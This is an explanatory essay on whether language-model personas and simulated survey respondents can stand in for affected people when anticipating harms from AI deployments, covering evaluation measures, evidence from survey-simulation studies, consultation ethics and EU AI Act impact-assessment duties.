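# Can simulated stakeholders from language models anticipate who a deployment will harm?

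## What simulated stakeholders are and what they would have to get right

A simulated stakeholder is a language model instructed to answer as a person or role that an AI system would affect. For example, an agency that plans to screen benefit claims with AI can tell a model to answer as a claimant, a caseworker or a landlord, ask each one what could go wrong, and treat the answers as a forecast. This is one method of harm anticipation, which means working out before release who a system could hurt, how, and how badly. The method is fast and cheap, and it provides a substitute for people a development team would struggle to find or pay. But models may be least accurate when portraying the people who are hardest for the team to reach.

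### Why teams miss harms before release

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, told authors to add a statement on the possible harmful uses of their research and the consequences of failure. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) examined 35 of that year's accepted papers. The three researchers thought that people working on AI now suffer mainly from what the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke called failures of imagination, where someone's picture of the future is too sparse to include what actually happens. Clarke distinguished these from failures of nerve, where someone can't imagine a new technology at all. Some NeurIPS authors wrote about harm only in connection with war, government or mass disaster. Some counted benefits to companies and governments as benefits in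 general, or assumed that bad intentions would come from users and never from developers. The people they overlooked were typically minorities.

Thirty-five short statements written to satisfy a new rule are weak evidence of how engineers think, and Boyarskaya and colleagues offer their explanation as a conjecture. But one of their cases shows how developers can fail to foresee a harm. Developers first built general sentiment classifiers, which label text as positive or negative, to assess product reviews. A team thinking about shoppers has no particular reason to think about people in crisis, but others later used such classifiers to predict suicidal intent.

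Developers' documentation gives a larger sample. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) collected 461,181 model cards, the short documents that accompany models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 14% had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact duplicates. In 52,983 cases the developer had left the template's request for risk information unfilled. Many of these uploads are probably minor variants of other models, and an empty section doesn't prove that the developer never considered the risks. But the cards that did discuss risks contained little about fraud and manipulation, which are common among recorded incidents.

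Teams may also leave out people they know their system will affect. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 people who build AI systems. Of these, 32% said their system affected people who do not use it, but only 11% had involved such people in development. For the general public, the figures were 28% and 4%. Respondents who expected their system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve that group. Those who involved anyone usually did so for commercial reasons, such as usability and fit with customers' expectations. One of the ten practitioners they also interviewed had found significant risks to a vulnerable group, but management cared only about bad press. A simulation might widen what a team can imagine, but it does nothing for a team that already knows whom it will affect and has no incentive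 to ask them.

### Who counts as a stakeholder

*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) describes two definitions of "stakeholder" from stakeholder theory, a branch of management thought. The narrow definition covers those whose support an organisation needs to exist, and the wide one covers everyone who can affect the organisation's purpose or be affected by it. Anticipating harm requires the wide definition, because the people a system hurts are often not its customers.

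A system can affect three groups of people. The first, and the easiest to anticipate, is its users. The second is the people it judges. At an automated passport gate, the user is the immigration officer who oversees the machine, and the person judged is the passenger. *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (2025), a paper on assessing risks to fundamental rights, calls the passenger an "AI subject". An academic whom students rate on Rate My Professors is in the same position. The third group is people who neither use the system nor are judged by it, such as the children of a claimant whose payments stop, or the landlord who doesn't get the rent. Value-Sensitive Design, a method for building human values into technology, uses the term "indirect stakeholders" for people whom a system affects without any interaction.

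Official guidance is just as broad about who counts as affected. In *Appendix A* of its framework for managing AI risk, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists end users separately from affected individuals and communities, a category that includes everyone "directly or indirectly affected". NIST also warns that harms may affect sub-groups differently, and that the people harmed are not always direct users.

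A definition of stakeholders that wide has no obvious limit, and for a public chatbot it includes nearly everyone, so in practice somebody shortens the list. For *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harms from biased systems, researchers asked a language model who would have a stake in a system that screens job candidates, and its answer included labour unions and advocacy groups. To keep the later survey manageable, they kept only four groups: applicants, marginalised applicant groups, the developer and the hiring company. That was a sensible choice for a survey, but it removed the unions before anyone could ask what they feared.

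### From a bare role to a digital twin

Persona prompting means describing a person in the instructions so that the model answers as that person. The shortest description is a role, such as "parent". *More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) used prompts such as "You are an elementary school teacher. Respond from that perspective." To anticipate harms, a team would add a description of the planned system and ask what might go wrong.

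Bare roles have the advantage that a program can generate more of them. The method in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) can start from developers, designers, decision-makers, end users and regulators. It prompts the model, in each role, for other stakeholders whom the system significantly affects or who have influence over it. It then repeats the prompt for each new role until a round adds nothing new or the program reaches a set limit. The program also merges roles whose descriptions are close in meaning, and a loose threshold would merge "claimant with a disability" into "claimant". A longer alternative starting list, which Zhou and colleagues draw from NIST, has more than twenty roles, but nearly all are professional, from system architects to procurement teams, so the expansion would have to add benefit claimants.

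The next step up is a demographic profile. Yao described each of 20 invented people at four levels of detail. The teacher becomes Sarah Johnson, a 34-year-old Black woman in Atlanta. The next level adds a degree, a household income of about $78,000, a husband, two children, a Baptist faith and moderate Democratic politics, and the top level adds a life story of about 150 words. Yao put 100 open questions to seven models at every level and measured how much the resulting opinions differed in meaning. The one-sentence role already produced most of the gain in variety. Adding name, age, race, gender and place reduced variety on three of the seven models, and the life story restored some of it. Yao points out that varied answers may still not resemble what real people would say. Still, the result weakens the common assumption that a longer profile is automatically better.

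The wording of the prompt also affects the answers. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 earlier papers and found nine common prompt formats, which combine three ways of assigning the role with three ways of signalling the group. A prompt can address the model directly ("You are…"), ask it to think of a person, or open an interview in which the model continues the interviewee's part. It can describe "a Hispanic woman", list categories as a form would ("a person of gender female"), or give only a name such as Ms. Garcia. These formats produce measurably different answers, so a team's findings about what "Hispanic women" would object to depend partly on the format it chose.

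Researchers call a simulated person who answers survey questions a synthetic respondent, and sometimes call a whole set of them a silicon sample. Most synthetic respondents are demographic profiles. A digital twin, however, is built from detailed data about one real person and is meant to answer new questions as that person would. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) describes how much data this takes. One research group recorded two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and put each transcript, about 6,500 words, into the prompt. Another asked 2,058 people more than 500 questions each, including 279 on personality, for a dataset called Twin-2K-500. Researchers can combine twins into any group of interest, but they can't separate a demographic profile into individuals.

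Twins are of limited use for anticipating harm because a team must first find each person and collect hours of their answers, and could spend some of that time asking what the person fears from the system. Twins may help when a team consults the same panel about many products, but they can't reveal an affected group that nobody thought to recruit.

*AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), a framework for AI systems that imitate people, classifies imitations by whether their target is an individual, a group or a generic human, and whether it is real or fictitious. A simulated stakeholder is usually a fictitious member of a real group, so its answers can only be compared with those of the group's real members. Group fidelity is how closely the simulated answers match the spread of answers those members give.

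The type of underlying model also matters. A base model is trained only to continue text. An instruction-tuned model, the kind used in commercial chatbots, is a base model trained further to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, compared 11 matched pairs of these models, using the same wording for both but formatting it as a chat for the instruction-tuned model and as plain text for the base model. When asked to pick one of five ratings, base models spread their probability almost evenly over the options, while instruction-tuned models concentrated it on one or two. Instruction-tuned models are therefore easier to instruct but leave less room for disagreement within a group, even before a persona is added to the prompt.

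### Three tests instead of one

"Can a simulation anticipate harm?" bundles together three abilities that need separate tests.

- **Naming the affected.** Does the simulation identify the groups that the system would touch, including people who never use it?
- **Naming what happens to them.** Does it list the harms that members of those groups would list?
- **Judging severity as they would.** Given a harm, does it rate the harm as badly as they do, with the same amount of disagreement?

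Boyarskaya and colleagues treat who is affected and how they are affected as separate questions. They add that severity depends on how vulnerable a person is and how much control they have over the system. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), a survey of the public, also separates a malfunction from its consequences. It first asks what could go wrong in a scenario and how likely that is, then what would follow and how likely that consequence is. People can see the malfunction clearly and miss what it leads to, or the reverse.

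The benefit-screening system illustrates how a model could identify a group at risk without identifying how the system would harm them. Suppose the model is asked for affected groups and correctly names claimants with fluctuating illnesses. Public writing about benefits would be enough to produce that answer. Prompted to speak as one of these claimants, the model lists biased decisions and loss of privacy, which would fit almost any AI system. A real claimant might instead explain that she filled in the form on a good day, her doctor's letter describes a bad one, and the system flagged the mismatch as possible fraud.

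Suppose it does list a six-week suspension of payments while staff check a flagged claim. It might rate this as moderately serious because the money eventually arrives. A claimant with savings could agree, but one without savings may have lost their flat by week six. The group and the harm are right but the severity is too low, so a team that ranks its repairs by severity will put this one too far down.

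A model could also reproduce a group's ratings of harms perfectly and still never come up with those harms unprompted, because in a typical rating study the researchers supply the text and the model supplies only a number. But a failure at an early step does affect the later ones. If a simulation starts by listing the affected groups and leaves one out, that group gets no simulated member, so the simulation neither generates nor rates its particular harms.

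### Harm recall, and why the total misleads

Harm recall is the share of the harms real people name that also appear in the simulation's output. It measures the second of these abilities, naming what happens.

In an invented example, an agency consults several groups about its benefit-screening system, and together they name 50 harms. More than one group names 40 of these, and only claimants with fluctuating illnesses name the other 10. The simulation finds 36 of the 40 shared harms and 2 of the other 10. Its overall recall is 76% (38 of 50), but its recall is only 20% for the harms that only those claimants named.

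Overall recall hides the failure because the shared harms outnumber the others four to one. If the agency had never consulted the ill claimants, its reference list would hold only the 40 shared harms and recall would be 90%, so leaving out the group that the simulation serves worst would raise the score. A recall figure therefore means little unless the reader knows who made the reference list. In a similar comparison, Zhou and colleagues matched simulated risks against 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had named in workshops, so their results measure agreement with people in the profession.

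Recall also depends on someone's judgment of whether "unfair decisions" matches the claimant's story about the good day and the bad day, and a lenient judge can raise it a lot. Nor does recall account for false alarms. A simulation that lists a thousand harms will probably include most of the 50, but the team would still have to pick them out of the list.

### Comparing judgments of severity

Severity needs another kind of measure because members of a group disagree, and comparing average ratings can hide that disagreement. In a small example from Occhipinti and colleagues, four men and four women rated an angry Reddit comment about laws restricting what women may do with their bodies, on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" (A) to "very offensive" (E). Two men chose B and two chose C. Two women chose A, one chose C and one chose E. If the five points run evenly from 0 to 1, both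 groups average 0.375, even though the men's ratings cluster in the lower middle and the women's span the whole scale.

The earth mover's distance (EMD) picks up the difference. Picture each set of ratings as a pile of earth spread over the scale. The distance is the smallest amount of work that turns one pile into the other, where work is the share of earth moved times the number of steps it travels. On a scale with K points,

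EMD(p, q) = sum over k from 1 to K−1 of |P_k − Q_k|

where p and q are the two distributions, and P_k and Q_k are their cumulative shares, meaning the fraction of ratings at point k or below. For the comment the sum runs as follows.

| Up to and including | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| D | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| **EMD** | | | **1.00** |

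The largest possible distance is K−1, which occurs when everyone in one group chooses A and everyone in the other chooses E. The score s = 1 − EMD/(K−1) therefore runs from 0 for total opposition to 1 for a perfect match. Here s = 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

A simulation that reproduced the men's answers exactly would score 0.75 on this comment if it were used to represent the women, so 0.75 is a useful benchmark for other scores. Occhipinti and colleagues ran Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, on the same comment and read off the probability it gave to each answer letter. With a man's profile in the prompt, it scored 0.91 against the men's answers. With a woman's profile, it put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all" and scored 0.67 against the women's answers. Spreading the probability evenly over the five points of the scale, which requires no knowledge of women, would have scored 0.85.

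The even spread does well because a spread-out guess almost automatically overlaps a spread-out group. That favours base models over instruction-tuned ones for reasons unrelated to how well they understand people. In small groups, one person's answer can also change the score a lot. If the one woman who chose E had chosen C, the distance between the groups would fall from 1.0 to 0.5. The full dataset has only about six ratings per text across all groups, and for many texts the Black or Asian "group" is a single person. These scores are therefore informative only when averaged over many texts. Even then, Occhipinti and colleagues rechecked their comparisons with a cruder measure, which gives credit only when the model's most probable answer is also the group's most frequent one.

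## Arguments for and against letting a model speak for affected people

There are four main reasons to expect a simulated stakeholder to misrepresent affected people: the text a model learns from, the way companies train it, how little a demographic profile reveals, and the knowledge people gain only by living through something. Each would cause different errors and need a different fix. The main argument for simulation is that development teams find out little without it. A separate objection is that developers owe people a consultation even if a model could predict everything they would say.

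### The argument from text

Language models learn about people from writing, and groups differ in how much of the writing about them is their own. Software developers describe their lives online at length, but people with severe learning disabilities, or old people who have never used the internet, appear mostly in text by relatives, doctors, officials and journalists. A model that answers as one of them has little else to draw on. Wang and colleagues, whose work Olteanu and colleagues summarise, call it misportrayal when a model gives outsiders' views in place of the group's own.

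If this argument is right, errors should be largest for the groups with the least first-hand text, and simulated answers should lean towards what outsiders believe. Models should be fairly good at naming these groups, because outsiders write about them, but worse at describing what would happen to them. In the benefits example, press coverage of fraud and charities' reports on hardship would shape the simulated claimant, because few people publish accounts of filling in the form.

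Some evidence suggests that models absorb a harsher picture of marginalised groups than people hold. In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues had 193 people and five open models rate 50 groups defined by combinations of identities. The models rated historically marginalised groups more negatively than the people did, and privileged groups more positively. They also matched the human ratings less closely for some groups than for others, with large gaps by disability, race, nationality, language and socio-economic status in every model. But this study of stereotypes had models judge groups from outside, so it leaves open how well they would answer as a member of one.

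Text also goes out of date. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model trained on data from before 2018 would not predict how social media users' privacy concerns shifted after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in March of that year. The paper was about models that stayed fixed after training. Current models can search the web, which weakens the point, but only for changes that somebody has written about.

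The argument from text is stronger against simulating opinions than against listing harms. A model needs many members' views, in roughly the right proportions, to reproduce the spread of opinion in a group, but it may need only one good account of a harm to list it, such as a thorough report by a disability charity. The difficulty is then getting the model to use that account.

### The argument from training

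A base model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Training penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next, and the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training text. So a perfect base model would still produce rare views, but only as often as they appear in that text.

If 2% of claimants' accounts mention the clash between a form that reflects a good day and a doctor's letter that reflects a bad one, there is about an 82% chance (0.98^10) that none of ten simulated claimants would mention it. Ten real claimants would be just as likely to miss it. But a team can run the model a thousand times for little money, and the harm would then almost certainly turn up.

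Further training can take this advantage away. Developers make an assistant by rewarding the answers that raters prefer, which doesn't reward a model for voicing a view as often as people hold it. If tuning cut the 2% to 0.01%, a thousand runs would have only about a 10% chance of finding the harm. These figures are invented, but tuning does concentrate a model's answers. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which chat-tuned models given a demographic profile put most of their probability on a single answer. Experiments that compare models before and after tuning also support this.

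If this argument is right, simulated members of a group will vary less than the real members do, a problem called flattening. Simulated claimants should keep raising harms that fit almost any AI system, and running more of them should mostly produce rewordings of the same harms. Base models should also show more variety than the assistants built from them. The argument gives much less reason to expect a model to fail when asked directly for unusual harms, because the model may still contain that knowledge.

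### The argument from labels

A demographic profile helps a model only if the traits in it predict what people think. Most studies test this by prompting a model with a profile, so a bad result could reflect the model's limitations rather than the traits. Orlikowski and colleagues instead trained models on real people's ratings, which gave the models a better chance of learning any link between traits and opinions. They combined five datasets in which Americans had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. Together these contain 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people on 21,632 texts, along with each rater's age, gender, race and education.

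The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to predict the rating a particular person gave a particular text. One version received only the text. Others also received the rater's four traits, an arbitrary ID number for the rater, or both.

For new texts rated by people in the training data, the traits improved predictions somewhat and the ID number improved them much more. Adding the traits to the ID made no substantial difference. For raters who were not in the training data, the traits gave almost no improvement over the text alone. If the model had learned how, say, older women with degrees tend to rate a curt email, the traits should have helped it predict the ratings of other older women with degrees.

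The traits helped with familiar raters because a unique combination of traits worked like an ID number, letting the model look up one person's habits. Orlikowski and colleagues compared people whose combination of traits nobody else in the test data shared with people who had a very common combination. The gains were largest for the unique profiles, and there were no consistent gains for the common ones. A company could be misled in the same way if it checked its simulated stakeholders against people whose answers were already in its training data. The simulations would look most accurate for people with rare combinations of traits, many of whom would belong to minorities.

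This is good evidence that four common traits are weak predictors of how one person will judge a text, at least in the United States and with small models. A smaller check on another model, Mistral 7B, showed the same pattern. I expect this to hold for larger models too, since no model can extract information that a label doesn't contain.

The result is weaker evidence about groups, because the score used only the model's single best guess for each rating, which can hide a real difference. If 60% of women and 55% of men would call a message unsafe, the best guess is "unsafe" for everyone, and knowing the rater's gender cannot improve the score. A good simulation of the two groups should still show the gap.

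The texts also covered everyday matters. Orlikowski and colleagues note that in earlier work, identity seemed to matter most when the content concerned it, as when LGBTQ people judge homophobic comments. Such cases are common in harm anticipation. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite a conflicting study by Fleisig and colleagues, in which demographic traits helped more than IDs did.

If the argument is right, adding more demographic detail will help little, but adding examples of a person's own past judgments will help a lot. The trained models' results are consistent with this, since with IDs they also came closer to the real spread of ratings on texts that divided people. But those examples exist only for people somebody has already recruited, and digital twins have the same limit.

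### The argument from experience

Standpoint theory, a school of thought in feminist philosophy, holds that people subject to an arrangement can come to know things about it that those who run it do not. For example, a blind person may know which part of an online form their screen reader skips, and someone who has claimed benefits for years may know that a late letter from one office triggers a penalty at another.

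This argument has a modest version and an ambitious one. In the modest version, claimants could write down what they know, but nobody has asked them. In the ambitious version, some of what they know cannot be put into words, such as what six weeks without money does to a person. The modest version is enough to cast doubt on a list of harms, and the ambitious one matters more for judging how severe the harms are.

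Neither shows that a model must fail. A model could learn from separate sources that some illnesses fluctuate, that forms require one fixed answer and that fraud checks flag inconsistencies, and combine these facts. Real claimants also have to guess, because the new system doesn't exist yet. If the argument is right, harm recall will be lowest for harms that depend on unwritten local practice. More published text or different tuning wouldn't fix that, but talking with claimants might.

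Agnew and colleagues also question how to interpret the answers. Researchers interpret a participant's answer by assuming that they would see things the same way in that person's place. Agnew and colleagues call this "the possibility of trading places". In their example, an alien wanders into a laboratory, nudges the mouse and registers a two on a seven-point preference scale, and the researcher has no grounds for reading the two as a preference. There is similar reason to doubt a model's answers. Models tend to favour the first option in a list, so a simulated claimant's choice may reflect only the order of the options.

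This objection has a decent answer when the goal is forecasting. A forecast can be useful even if nobody shares the forecaster's point of view, as long as the forecaster's past predictions have been accurate. So a team would need to test its simulations on earlier systems whose harms are already known, and hope that their accuracy carries over to the new system.

### The case for simulation

Agnew and colleagues reviewed 16 proposals for replacing human participants with models (13 papers or technical reports and three commercial products). The proposals mentioned speed and scale (14), lower costs (8), more diverse data (8) and protecting participants from harm (6). Ten were broadly in favour of substitution, five were mixed and one was critical.

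The best argument for using a model to anticipate harm is that it has probably been trained on advocacy reports, court judgments and accounts of past incidents that a product team has never opened. The argument from text is that much of this material comes from outsiders, but the product team are usually outsiders too, and have read less. FRA (2025), the EU's fundamental rights agency, interviewed providers and deployers of high-risk AI, along with experts. It found that many of those developing, selling and using such systems do not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically. A model can anticipate harm better than these teams even if it does so less well than claimants.

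Recruiting people to talk about painful subjects can also distress them. A claimant who lost a flat after a wrong decision may have to relive it for a stranger's risk register. One proposal in the review cites experiments on what to say to someone who is suicidal. Agnew and colleagues accept that the technical flaws of models undercut the other three motives but not the motive of protecting participants. But they want developers to ask the communities concerned whether they want to give up their role. Some people would rather speak about a painful subject themselves than have a model do it for them.

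The last argument for simulation is that the realistic alternative is often no consultation at all. The survey by Kallina and colleagues suggests that most teams whose systems affect non-users never involve them. If a team would have asked nobody, even a mediocre simulation adds something. But simulation could also replace some consultations that would have taken place.

The invented example about benefits shows how this can go wrong for a minority. The simulation found 36 of the 40 shared harms that consultation turned up, but only 2 of the 10 that only claimants with fluctuating illnesses named. Suppose that a team working alone would think of 25 of the shared harms and none of the other 10. Suppose also that 100 such teams adopt simulation, 30 of them instead of consulting people.

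| | 70 teams that would have asked nobody | 30 teams that would have consulted | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared harms found | +770 | −120 | +650 |
| Ill claimants' harms found | +140 | −240 | −100 |

The teams find more harms in total but fewer of those that only the ill claimants would have named. With these numbers, simulation helps the ill claimants only if fewer than 20 of the 100 teams would otherwise have consulted claimants. The argument from realistic alternatives therefore depends on how many consultations simulation replaces. It can hold for most people and still fail for those a team was most likely to overlook.

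### Whether consultation is owed whatever it yields

Agnew and colleagues think that treating consultation only as a way of finding things out, as the discussion so far has done, leaves out much of its purpose. They follow Sherry Arnstein, who argued in 1969 that real participation in public planning must redistribute power to people who lack it. They draw two requirements from her argument. Representation means bringing people's interests into a process and responding when those interests change, and inclusion means that people exercise some power over the process themselves.

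On this view, a simulation does not include people at all, and it represents them only weakly because it draws on things they once wrote and gives them no way to correct it. Real participants can withhold their data, drop out, complain or resist, and they can take an unethical project to a regulator or a newspaper. When a model takes their place, the developer holds those powers instead, and nobody asks the people portrayed whether they agree. Agnew and colleagues find it ironic that some proposals offer simulated members of marginalised communities as a cure for exclusion, given how often researchers have excluded and exploited those communities.

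Even a simulation that reproduced every claimant's words would leave the claimants with no say. Better models would therefore not resolve this objection, and measurements of harm recall or group fidelity cannot settle it.

The best reply is that the objection applies to replacing people, and a team can use a simulation without replacing anyone. It might run one before a consultation to prepare better questions, or use the output as a checklist without treating it as a representative of affected people. Olteanu and colleagues distinguish between relieving people of drudgery or possible harm, standing in for them when they want to delegate a task, and displacing them to their detriment. Agnew and colleagues themselves say that substitution might become acceptable if participants helped to set the agenda, monitored whether their simulated substitutes were conveying their concerns, and had ways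 to object and seek redress.

Defenders of simulation can also argue that real consultations often give people little power either, and Agnew and colleagues agree that "participation" often refers to shallow exercises. This argument helps their case less than it seems to, because a claimant at a badly run session can still walk out and call a journalist, which a simulated claimant can't do.

The reply therefore succeeds when a team uses simulations internally and describes them honestly, but fails once the team reports that it has "heard from claimants" when it has only a model's output. If a team is never going to consult anyone, a simulation may still prevent some harm, but it does not replace the consultation the team owes the people affected.

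### What EU law asks of deployers

The EU's AI Act requires some organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using certain high-risk systems. The duty covers public bodies (such as an agency that screens benefit claims), private firms that provide public services, and some others such as banks and insurers. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, the assessment must identify the categories of people and groups likely to be affected in the specific context, and the specific risks of harm to them. The article does not require deployers to find out how bad the affected people would consider each harm.

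The article also does not require deployers to consult affected people. The Act mentions involving them only in its preamble. Under the European Commission's *Recital 96*, deployers "could involve relevant stakeholders", including representatives of affected groups, where appropriate, to collect information for the assessment. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty of its own. This one also treats involvement as a way to gather information, a view of participation that Agnew and colleagues reject. A deployer could argue that a simulation gathers the same information, and neither the article nor the recital rules that out.

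ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, called stakeholder engagement "essential" to these assessments. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), from the consumer body CECU, argues that a meaningful assessment must include deliberation with affected groups, and that deployers should document the discussions so that others can review them.

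The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July but left the requirements on affected groups unchanged. It rewrote the paragraph on overlap with data protection law. If a deployer's data protection impact assessment already meets one of the obligations, the deployer may now refer to it or copy in the relevant parts. The EU's AI Office must also produce a template questionnaire that allows for this.

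EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine campaigning organisations that opposed the amendments as a whole, welcomed the survival of the rights assessment but warned about this shortcut. Data protection assessments focus on the processing of personal data and may not identify every affected group. They could easily miss a landlord who goes unpaid because the system stopped a tenant's benefits. The shortcut is narrow on paper, since it applies only to obligations that the data protection assessment has already met, but its effect will depend largely on whether anyone checks a deployer's claim to have met them.

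The amendments also delayed the duty's start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that starts screening claims before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change its system's design could therefore run the system for more than two years before it has to write down whom the system might hurt.

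## Survey comparisons: accurate averages and inaccurate groups

Opinion surveys provide the largest test of these arguments. Polling organisations have asked thousands of people the same questions and recorded each person's age, race, education and income, so researchers can give a model those profiles and questions and compare its answers with theirs. Early results were encouraging, but they mostly concerned averages over a whole population, and a team anticipating harm needs to know how particular groups differ from the average.

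### From silicon samples to doubts

The hope that simulated respondents can stand in for real people dates from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle et al., 2023), which put demographic profiles into a model's prompt and asked it questions from US political surveys. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), the simulated answers reproduced aggregate patterns in the real data, and the idea of using such "silicon samples" spread from there.

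The method did not require the model to be right about each person. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026), an unfinished draft, credits Argyle and colleagues with the point that random mistakes can cancel out in a large sample. Suppose the error in each simulated answer is the sum of b, which every simulated member of a group shares, and a random part of typical size σ. The average over n simulated members is then off by b, give or take about σ/√n. Going from 100 to 10,000 simulated members cuts the random part of the average's error to a tenth but doesn't change b. A silicon sample therefore works for a group only if the model's shared error about that group is small.

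Much of the appeal of simulated surveys was that they could cover small groups. An ordinary poll of 1,000 adults reaches very few people from a small minority, but a program can generate any number of simulated members.

Two studies soon raised doubts. Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built a test from surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. According to *Speak vs. Know* (2026), they found that model answers over-represented some groups and under-represented others. Shor and colleagues add that the match was especially poor for older adults, Mormons and widowed people. Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, found that models could reproduce overall results but not the links between people's characteristics and their opinions. The answers also changed as companies updated the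 models, and were worse when the profile left out party and ideology. Shor and colleagues say that later papers have generally cited this study as a success in reproducing overall results.

Even the overall results depend on the question. Chen and colleagues asked four models for the probability of each answer to ten questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes. The models' distributions were very close to the real ones, scoring between 0.011 and 0.023 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Verasight, a survey company with a commercial interest in the answer, reported in *Synthetic Sampling Report II* an error of about 4 percentage points on Donald Trump's approval rating, but much worse results on new and less polarised questions. *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026, a different team from the Wang and colleagues who wrote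 about misportrayal) tested eleven open models on surveys about economic inequality and national identity. Between 22% and 51% of the simulated answers would have had to change to match the real distribution.

*When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that differences in how much people disagree could explain this mixed record, since earlier work suggests that persona prompting works better where people largely agree. Shor and colleagues point out that Argyle and colleagues' success could also partly reflect survey results that the model saw in training. No such results exist for an unreleased benefit-screening system.

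### Why the survey average is the standard to beat

In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The questions covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values. Ratto prompted the models to answer as groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The models' answers were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer.

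This is a sensible standard because using the average to estimate a group's answers assumes that groups don't differ. A persona is only useful if it gets closer to the group's answers than the average does.

Let m be the survey average and m + d a group's real answer, so that using the average to predict the group's answer misses by |d|. If the model gets the overall level right but multiplies the group's difference by r, its answer is m + rd, which misses by |r − 1| × |d|. The persona is therefore more accurate than the average when r is between 0 and 2, meaning that it gets the direction of the difference right and less than doubles its size. In an invented survey where 50% of all claimants trust the agency but only 40% of those who left school early do, a persona for the early leavers would be more accurate than the average if its answer fell between 30% and 50%.

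| What the simulation does to the 10-point difference | Simulated answer for early school leavers | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks it to a fifth | 48% | 8 points |
| Removes it (the survey average) | 50% | 10 points |
| Reverses it at half size | 55% | 15 points |
| Stretches it to 2.5 times its size | 25% | 15 points |

Researchers use "compression" to mean making groups look too alike. If the overall level is right, compressed predictions can never be less accurate than predicting the overall average for every group. Predictions that reverse a difference between groups, or more than double it, are always less accurate than the average. Ratto's models did worse than the average, so they must have made other mistakes besides compression.

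One of those mistakes could be getting the overall level wrong. A model that estimates every group 12 points too high will be less accurate than the average in this example, even if it gets every difference between groups right. The comparison is a little unfair because the average comes from the real survey, while the model has to estimate the overall level. A team with an unreleased system has no survey average to use. Ratto's result shows that these personas would have made the surveys' group estimates worse, but it doesn't show whether the models had some usable information about group differences.

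*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) comes closer to settling that, because it also tests models that had the overall result in the prompt. It expresses accuracy as the number of real group members whose answers would be equally informative. Across 113 recent poll questions, the overall result alone was worth 11 real members for predicting how supporters of different parties answered. With that result in the prompt, two mid-sized open models reached 14 and 20, so they added some information about the groups. The three smallest open models, given the same result, scored only 3 to 9, lower than if they had simply copied it.

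Samples this small are imprecise. On a question that splits a group evenly, a random sample of 11 people has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, and a sample of 20 has a standard error of about 11 points. The better of the two models, with a real poll to start from, was about as informative as asking 20 people. For twenty demographic and political groups in the GSS, the population average was as informative as asking 36 real members. It was more informative for these groups than for party supporters, presumably because they differ less from the population.

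Chen and colleagues applied a similar standard to individuals. They built a lookup table that returns the answer real people with a given profile most often choose. On the GSS questions, the table was right 58.9% of the time. The best of the four models tied with it, and an ordinary regression on the same demographics reached 62.2%. On 16 questions from the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries, the table was right 38.8% of the time. When the models had to give a single answer, they were right between 17% and 25% of the time. The table needs real answers to the same question, so it can't be used for a new system. But the comparison shows that the models added nothing to what the demographics implied.

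### Whose answers are least accurate

Across all his questions, Ratto found lower accuracy for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. These are largely the people a benefits agency would most need to hear from.

The Pew Research Center tested digital twins of members of its survey panel. According to Wang and colleagues, Pew gave a model each person's demographic profile and earlier answers and had it complete new questionnaires as that person. *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (Smith et al., 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Black adults and Republicans. Twins built from long interviews contain more information and may do better.

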